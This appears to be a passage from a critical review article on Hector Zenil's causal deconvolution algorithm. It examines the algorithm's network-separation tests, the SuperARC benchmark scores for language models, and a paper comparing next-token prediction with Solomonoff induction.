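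The printed code also differs from the description. The row functions compare seven cells with the next six, then move along one cell, so successive windows overlap. The PID functions compute only mutual information, which measures how much one variable reduces uncertainty about another, and never divide it into shared, unique and combined parts. The BDM row function takes the difference in complexity between neighbouring windows without flipping any cell. If these functions produced the published comparison, it tested three ways of scoring adjacent windows rather than of separating mechanisms.

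The number of distinct values doesn't indicate accuracy either. A method that gave each pixel a random number would produce more distinct values than any of the three, without separating anything.

Zenil and colleagues tested the rivals' ability to separate the two regions on only one picture, one of the three extra cases with rules 60 and 110. Both rivals divided it with a horizontal line "in a random place", although the true border runs from top to bottom. The line is probably an artefact of sorting. The code orders pixels with equal values row by row, so a cutoff among many tied pixels separates the upper rows from the lower ones. The failure of the two adapted methods on one picture is too little evidence for a general claim about PID or NCD.

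### Separating networks

The network tests used complete graphs, Erdős–Rényi graphs and scale-free graphs. In an Erdős–Rényi graph, links are placed at random, in these tests between half of all possible pairs of nodes. In a scale-free graph, a few nodes have many links and most have few. The researchers built each scale-free graph from a triangle, adding nodes one at a time and giving each new node two links, which were more likely to go to nodes that already had many.

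In the first test, three random links joined a complete graph of 20 nodes to a scale-free graph of 100 nodes. The algorithm separated the two, and the last preprint describes 20 such cases. It also separated scale-free graphs from Erdős–Rényi graphs when three links joined them. Zenil and colleagues compare the number of links per node in the resulting parts with the number expected for each kind of graph, but give no error rate for these cases. They also divided regular trees of size 6 and 10, but a single rule had produced each tree, so there was no correct division to recover.

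Zenil and his colleagues say the algorithm separated the graphs because a program for each graph, plus a list of the links joining them, is longer in total than one program for the whole network. This is true of almost any way of dividing a network, so it can't explain why the algorithm chose the correct division.

The first test is also easy for ordinary methods. The complete graph has 190 links and the scale-free graph has 197, so the three joining links are less than 1 per cent of the total. Every path between the two graphs must use one of these three links. There are 2,000 pairs of nodes with one node in each graph, so each joining link carries the shortest paths of about 667 pairs on average. Methods based on edge betweenness delete the links that carry the largest number of shortest paths, so they would probably find these three quickly.

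A simple minimum-cut method, which finds the fewest links whose removal splits the network, would do worse because it could cut off a single scale-free node by removing two links. But the smallest cut between two chosen nodes would usually be the three joining links if one node were in the complete graph and the other were a well-connected node in the scale-free graph. Node degree also helps distinguish the two graphs, since every node in the complete graph has at least 19 links and most scale-free nodes have only a few. Zenil and colleagues cite edge-betweenness, spectral and minimum-cut methods in the preprint but tested none of them, so the experiments can't show that their own method is better.

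The last preprint adds a network made from a small Erdős–Rényi graph, a star (one hub linked to all other nodes) and a complete graph. The researchers used Algorithm 2, which cuts the sorted list of link contributions at large gaps. They report four gaps above the threshold and say the largest components matched the three original graphs. Four cuts divide a list into five groups, so some smaller groups must have been left over or merged. The researchers call the match perfect in the text but write only "with high accuracy" in the caption. This test is more relevant to the claim of automatic separation than the others because the user did not specify the number of parts. However, it is a single example, and the preprint doesn't give the value of ε.

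### Adding random links

To find out when the method fails, Zenil and colleagues used increasing numbers of random links to join scale-free graphs to Erdős–Rényi graphs, with 200 composite graphs in all. They measured precision, the share of links the method identified as joining links that actually were. The separation remained reliable when the graphs grew along with the number of joining links, but when the graphs stayed at 40 nodes, precision peaked at about 0.9, with joining links at around 32.5 per cent, and then fell until the two graphs became indistinguishable.

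If 32.5 per cent is a share of all links, picking links at random would give a precision of 0.325, so the peak is a good result. False positives stayed at about 5 per cent and, in the sample of graphs shown, all lay inside the Erdős–Rényi graph. This makes sense because a random link within a random graph looks much like one leading out of it. The supplement does not give the number of joining links the method missed. But if the number of false positives stayed constant, precision could fall only if the method correctly identified fewer joining links, even as their total number rose.

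The researchers then claim that the method still works when 82.5 per cent of all links are random. They get this figure by adding 0.325 and 0.5, which are not shares of the same total. The 0.5 is the density of the Erdős–Rényi graph, so half of its possible links exist. All of those links are random, and their share of the whole network depends on the sizes of the two graphs.

It is unclear from the supplement whether the 40 nodes are in each graph or in both together. With 40 in each, the Erdős–Rényi graph would have about 390 links and the scale-free graph 77. The joining links, at 32.5 per cent of the total, would number about 225, and 89 per cent of all links would be random. With 20 nodes in each, about 81 per cent would be random. The claimed percentage may therefore be roughly right, though only by accident, or even too low.

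Even a high percentage of random links would not demonstrate robustness, because most of them are inside the Erdős–Rényi graph, where they do not disturb the scale-free graph. If the Erdős–Rényi graph had 100 nodes instead of 40, it would have about 2,475 links. With the same scale-free graph and the same 225 joining links, 97 per cent of all links would be random, but the scale-free graph would be no harder to recognise.

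## Reception and role in Zenil's case against purely statistical AI

In the 2018 preprint, Zenil and colleagues conclude that current machine learning, including deep learning, is "ill-equipped" for problems of inference, explanation and causation. They argue that such methods sort data by shared features and then treat resemblance as evidence of a common origin. They offer causal deconvolution as a complement and suggest using it to examine a convolutional neural network, a type used mainly for images, and group its learned features by likely source. They didn't test this or run any experiments on neural networks, so their case against deep learning rests on general argument. They also waver about how far to move away from statistics. In the abstract they speak of "complementing other statistically oriented approaches", but in the conclusion they look forward to a framework "removed from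 traditional statistics and classical probability".

KAUST made bolder claims than the paper in its 2019 article, suggesting that the approach "could form the basis of a universal model of AI" and stating that the algorithm finds "the shortest combination of programs" that could produce the mixed data. Zenil and colleagues had called finding the shortest programs "secondary", because they only needed to tell the parts apart. Their two network algorithms output a network with some edges removed, not a program. KAUST also mentioned tangled molecular and genomic data, although the experiments used only artificial data.

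### Uptake outside the group

*Nature* produced a video about the work, and the journal's summary of the article repeats the contrast between statistical features and causal mechanisms. No one outside the team appears to have published a replication of the 2019 experiments or a detailed critique of the separation algorithm. Vitányi's criticism concerns only the complexity estimates that the algorithm uses.

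Those estimates have been used more than the algorithm. *SuperARC* (Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Zenil's group, reports that several groups use CTM and BDM in psychological testing. An earlier study by Zenil's group used them to score how well people produce random-looking sequences, an ability that peaked at about age 25. Scoring a sequence this way doesn't involve splitting it by mechanism, so these uses don't support causal deconvolution.

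The group itself carried the idea into machine learning. Neural networks normally learn by following the slope of an error function, which requires the function to be smooth, or differentiable. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues say that an earlier paper from the group made this requirement "redundant" by searching for models with algorithmic complexity instead. An outsider's close reading of that earlier paper, which reran none of its experiments, turned up several problems:

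- The search goes through candidate parameters from the simplest upwards and keeps the best so far. This avoids slopes, but it is brute force and would be hopeless for a model with many parameters.
- The error function adds up squared complexities. By the coding theorem, a complexity is already the negative logarithm of a probability, so the plain sum measures how probable the data are under the model. Squaring has no such justification.
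- The printed formula for the complexity of one object given another assigns the same value to every pair in the table, so it can't rank them.

The second and third problems may be errors only in the write-up, not in the software. The first is a limit of the method, so it is still unclear whether complexity can replace slopes on problems of realistic size.

### Testing language models with SuperARC

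King's College London announced a benchmark from Zenil's group in *New study introduces a test for artificial superintelligence* (2025). The benchmark applies the same estimates to AI models, and *Nature Communications* published it in June 2026. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues equate understanding data with finding a short program that reproduces and continues the data, and they base several tasks on this idea.

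In one task, three time-series forecasting models had to predict the last digit of binary sequences. On random sequences, where no predictor can beat guessing, all three performed at about chance level. On "climbers", sequences that CTM and BDM rate as simpler than they look, Lag-Llama was right about 70 per cent of the time, while TimeGPT-1 and Chronos barely reached 50 per cent. In another task, ChatGPT wrote programs in various languages to generate number sequences, and most of the correct programs simply printed the sequence. General-purpose language models also had to write several different formulas or Python scripts for the same sequence, and their accuracy fell as the sequences became more complex.

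The headline scores come from a task called SuperARC-seq, in which each model had to supply formulas for 100 short binary sequences. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues divided the correct answers into copies of the sequence, lists of the positions of its 1s, and everything else, which they took as a sign of real abstraction. The score is

φ = δ₁ρ₁ + δ₂ρ₂/10 + δ₃ρ₃/100

where ρ₁ is the share of answers showing abstraction, ρ₂ the share that list positions and ρ₃ the share that copy. Each δ measures how far answers of that type compress the sequence, on a scale from 0 to 1.

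| System | Correct answers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI/BDM/CTM | 100%, all showing abstraction | 1.000 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 100%, all listing positions | 0.042 |
| Claude 3.7 | 81%, all listing positions | 0.033 |
| Claude 3.5 | 20%, of which 6 points showed abstraction | 0.033 |
| ChatGPT-4o-mini | 100%, all copies | 0.008 |
| ChatGPT-5, ChatGPT-5.2, Claude 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro | none | 0.000 |

The best-scoring language models in the table date from 2024 and early 2025, and the newest from late 2025. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues conclude that models can regress in "fundamental algorithmic reasoning" while improving on tests designed around human abilities. The table is weak evidence for this, because ChatGPT-4.5 leads only by listing the positions of the 1s, which the researchers describe as soft copying with "no abstraction". The apparent regression from ChatGPT-4.5 to ChatGPT-5 is therefore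 a change from copying every sequence indirectly to getting every one wrong.

A copy would have counted as correct, and ChatGPT-4o-mini, a much weaker model, produced one every time. It is hard to believe that ChatGPT-5.2 couldn't copy a short string of digits. Perhaps the newer models attempted real formulas and made mistakes, or perhaps a problem with the prompt or the marking lowered their scores. The researchers checked that the scores stay stable when they resample the 100 sequences, but that wouldn't reveal a fault affecting every sequence.

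### Whether the test favours its makers

The group's own method, CTM/BDM, has the perfect score in the top row, which it shares with AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer can run. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues write that CTM/BDM "would achieve perfect scores" and excels "by design", which suggests that they derived the score rather than measured it.

It also conflicts with the theory. The best program for a random string is essentially a copy of the string, and SuperARC-seq divides the credit for copies by 100, so no system could score 1 on random strings. Yet the researchers claim that algorithmic information theory can predict a sequence "regardless of the string's complexity".

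The compression factor has a flaw of its own. For each answer it is

δ = tanh( nBDM(sequence) ÷ nBDM(formula) )

where nBDM is the BDM value rescaled to the range possible for an object of that size, and tanh is a function that keeps the result below 1. The rescaling removes the effect of length, although length is what compression is supposed to reduce. Suppose a 20-bit sequence has an nBDM of 0.8 and a 400-bit formula for it has an nBDM of 0.4. The ratio is 2 and δ is 0.96, close to the maximum, for a formula twenty times as long as the sequence. An exact copy has a ratio of 1 and so gets 0.76, the value in the published table for ChatGPT-4o-mini.

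The choice of sequences also helps the group's method. The language models did much better on 90 additional sequences of whole numbers, but the researchers left these out of the main ranking because the models might have memorised well-known sequences. That worry is reasonable for the Fibonacci numbers or the primes, but CTM also relies on stored answers, in its table of short strings.

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues defend BDM by arguing that it is most accurate for short sequences and that their conclusions rest on broad patterns of failure. This is partly right, because a wrong answer scores zero whatever BDM's value, so the failures of the newest models don't depend on BDM. But the comparison with a perfect rival and the selection of climbers do depend on it. SuperARC-seq shows that certain models handled certain prompts badly, but it can't show that CTM/BDM would do better, because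 the researchers don't report giving CTM/BDM the same task under the same conditions.

They go further and argue that AI can progress "only" in combination with symbolic approaches, meaning explicit rules and programs. They base this on a proof that better prediction goes with better compression. The proof would apply equally to a neural network that compressed well, so it can't rule one out.

### What next-token training guarantees

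Zenil and colleagues argue more carefully in the 2026 paper on language models, where they compare these models with Solomonoff induction. This ideal method of prediction considers every program whose output begins with the data seen so far, and weights each program's prediction of what comes next by 2^(−length), as in algorithmic probability. Solomonoff induction can't be computed exactly, but several researchers have argued that language models approximate it.

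A language model learns by assigning probabilities to the next token, a word or piece of a word, and adjusting them to reduce its average loss. If P is the distribution of the training text and Q is the model's distribution, then

average loss = H(P) + D(P‖Q)

H(P) is the entropy of the training text, which training can't change. D(P‖Q) measures the mismatch between the text's distribution, P, and the model's, Q, and is zero when they are identical. The loss is therefore lowest when the model reproduces the distribution of its training text. The formula doesn't include programs or their lengths. More computing power brings Q closer to P but doesn't change the goal.

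The argument is correct, but it only concerns what the training objective guarantees. Zenil and colleagues accept that a network might learn something like Solomonoff induction because it helps to predict the text. They discuss work by Grau-Moya and others, who used ordinary methods to train networks on the outputs of universal Turing machines, aiming to teach them general prediction strategies. Zenil and colleagues attribute the preference for simple programs to the choice of data. That is fair, but it also means that a purely statistical learner can acquire this preference from suitable examples.

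Wan and Mei defend the opposing view. According to Zenil and colleagues, Wan and Mei turn a trained language model into part of a family of programs for a universal machine. Each program contains a compressed code for a text, and the better the model predicts the text, the shorter the code. The sum of 2^(−length) over these programs cannot exceed the full Solomonoff sum, which includes them all. Lowering the model's loss raises this partial sum.

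The main question is how much of the full sum the partial sum captures. A lower bound can rise without approaching the true value, because programs outside the family could still hold most of the weight. Zenil and colleagues note that Wan and Mei, in a later version, explicitly assume that the two sums are close. Zenil and colleagues call the construction complementary to their own argument, although in their abstract they say that their results "contradict" the literature that treats language models as estimators of Solomonoff induction. The two sides seem to agree on the mathematics, but they differ over whether the assumption holds for real models.

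### The test of 26 checkpoints

To test this, Zenil's group examined 26 saved versions of language models with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters. They defined a small set of 177,591 programs that generate sequences of the digits 0, 1 and 2. Some repeat a single digit or a pattern, and others compute each digit from the one or two before it. For this set, the group could calculate a program-weighted prediction exactly. The program that always prints 1 takes 3.58 bits to encode, while a rule based on the last two digits takes 20.43 bits and so gets about 117,000 times less weight.

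The benchmark was the Krichevsky–Trofimov (KT) code, which predicts each digit from how often it has appeared so far, regardless of the pattern's complexity. If a mixture of predictors includes KT with weight w, its total loss can exceed KT's by at most log₂(1/w) bits on any sequence. For a weight of 0.10 the limit is 3.32 bits, and a reference mixture the group built came within 0.01 bits of it. All 26 checkpoints exceeded the limit on their worst sequence of 24 digits. Their losses exceeded KT's by 4.5 bits at best, 36.5 at the median and 128 at worst.

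In their worst cases, at least half the checkpoints trailed KT by more than blind guessing ever could. A predictor that always gave each digit a probability of one third would trail KT by at most 32.4 bits over 24 digits. These checkpoints must have assigned high probabilities to continuations that didn't occur.

But the limit of 3.32 bits comes from the group's choice to give KT a tenth of the weight. In Solomonoff induction, KT's weight would depend on the length of a program for it. If that program took 30 bits, a perfect Solomonoff predictor could trail KT by about 30 bits, so a model that trails by more than 3.32 bits may still approximate Solomonoff induction. Zenil and colleagues acknowledge that a model might keep to a larger limit, so they followed some of the checkpoints for 256 digits. Three levelled off about 7 to 13 bits behind KT, while three others kept falling further behind.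 Continued growth is better evidence against the Solomonoff view, because any fixed weight for KT implies a fixed limit.

The group's other findings provide less evidence on the question. In 80 of 91 tests the predictions didn't fit any mixture of the 177,591 programs, but every program in the set is deterministic, so a model fails if it gives any probability to a sequence that none of them produces. Larger models came closer to program-weighted prediction in one family and moved away from it in another, and putting spaces between the digits changed the results substantially. Zenil and colleagues therefore claim no effect of size. They also limit their conclusions to how these models predict digits in this artificial world.

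A smaller experiment in the same paper tested the value of explicit programs. The researchers drew 48 hidden programs from a list of 11,250, revealed 16 bits of each program's output and asked various methods to predict the next 64. A small neural network trained only on those 16 bits got 54.4 per cent right. Methods that searched the list did better, but they had an advantage because the list contained the right answer. Weighting programs by length scored 65.4 per cent and weighting them by BDM 64.3 per cent, while giving every matching program equal weight scored 74.8 per cent. BDM picked out the exact program more often than equal weighting, in 27.1 per cent of cases against 16.7. The result supports searching through explicit mechanisms, but it fits poorly with the idea behind causal deconvolution that shorter programs deserve more belief.

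### How Zenil's position has moved

In Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), an interview published a week after SuperARC, Zenil described two schools of thought. One holds that language models only parrot their training data, and the other that pattern matching and more data are enough for general intelligence. Zenil had stood between them, but now thought the deep-learning school "more right than I believed at the beginning". He also said that the models compress "a model of the world" and can do some very basic abstract reasoning. This was a concession, because in 2019 he had listed abstraction and inference among the things deep learning couldn't yet handle.

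Zenil still held the larger thesis. Asked about AI, Zenil said that some systems had just proved mathematical problems open for 50 years, "in a very creative way", but credited this to their connection to symbolic tools. The interview's introduction describes a case that fits this explanation less well. Liam Price, a 23-year-old amateur, used ChatGPT to solve Erdős Problem #1196, a 60-year-old question about sets of numbers. Nautilus reports that mathematicians verified the main logical breakthrough after ChatGPT had supplied it, so their checking doesn't explain where the idea came from.

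AI systems proved much more famous theorems in the months that followed. These successes are strong evidence against the view, which Zenil still expressed in the interview, that such systems can only recombine what they have seen before. Whether they are also evidence against the need for symbolic tools depends on how each system worked. A proof checker contributes to the discovery if it rejects failed attempts during the search, but not if it only certifies the final text.

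In the 2026 paper, however, Zenil and colleagues define symbolic model synthesis so broadly that the distinction may not matter. Their definition includes any system that builds and tests explicit programs, equations, proofs or causal models, whether or not it has a separate symbolic part. A neural network that does this internally "counts as a model-synthesis system". They add that their argument does not show that only CTM or their method of perturbing data can do this. A network that proves a theorem unaided would thus meet their requirement, although many people would see it as a success for the deep-learning school.

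They maintain that the thesis is falsifiable. A counterexample would be a system that trains repeatedly on its own output and keeps making externally verified discoveries in changing fields, "without functionally equivalent mechanism construction or independent evaluation". The last condition is very hard to meet. A new proof or working program is itself an explicit structure of the kind they list, so a defender could always say the system must have performed model synthesis to produce it.

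Narrower versions can be tested. In another of their experiments, a program that learned only from its own guesses correctly predicted 53.8 per cent of later bits after 14 rounds, while one that received a true bit each round reached 99.0 per cent. The result supports the modest claim that self-improvement needs an outside check, although the second program also had more information than the first.

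Zenil and colleagues propose a harder test, in which surface patterns change between environments but the underlying mechanisms stay the same. A system that learns mechanisms should adapt faster each time, while one that only matches distributions should have to start again. The result could count against the thesis only if the experimenters decided beforehand which systems are purely statistical and kept to that classification even if one of them succeeded.
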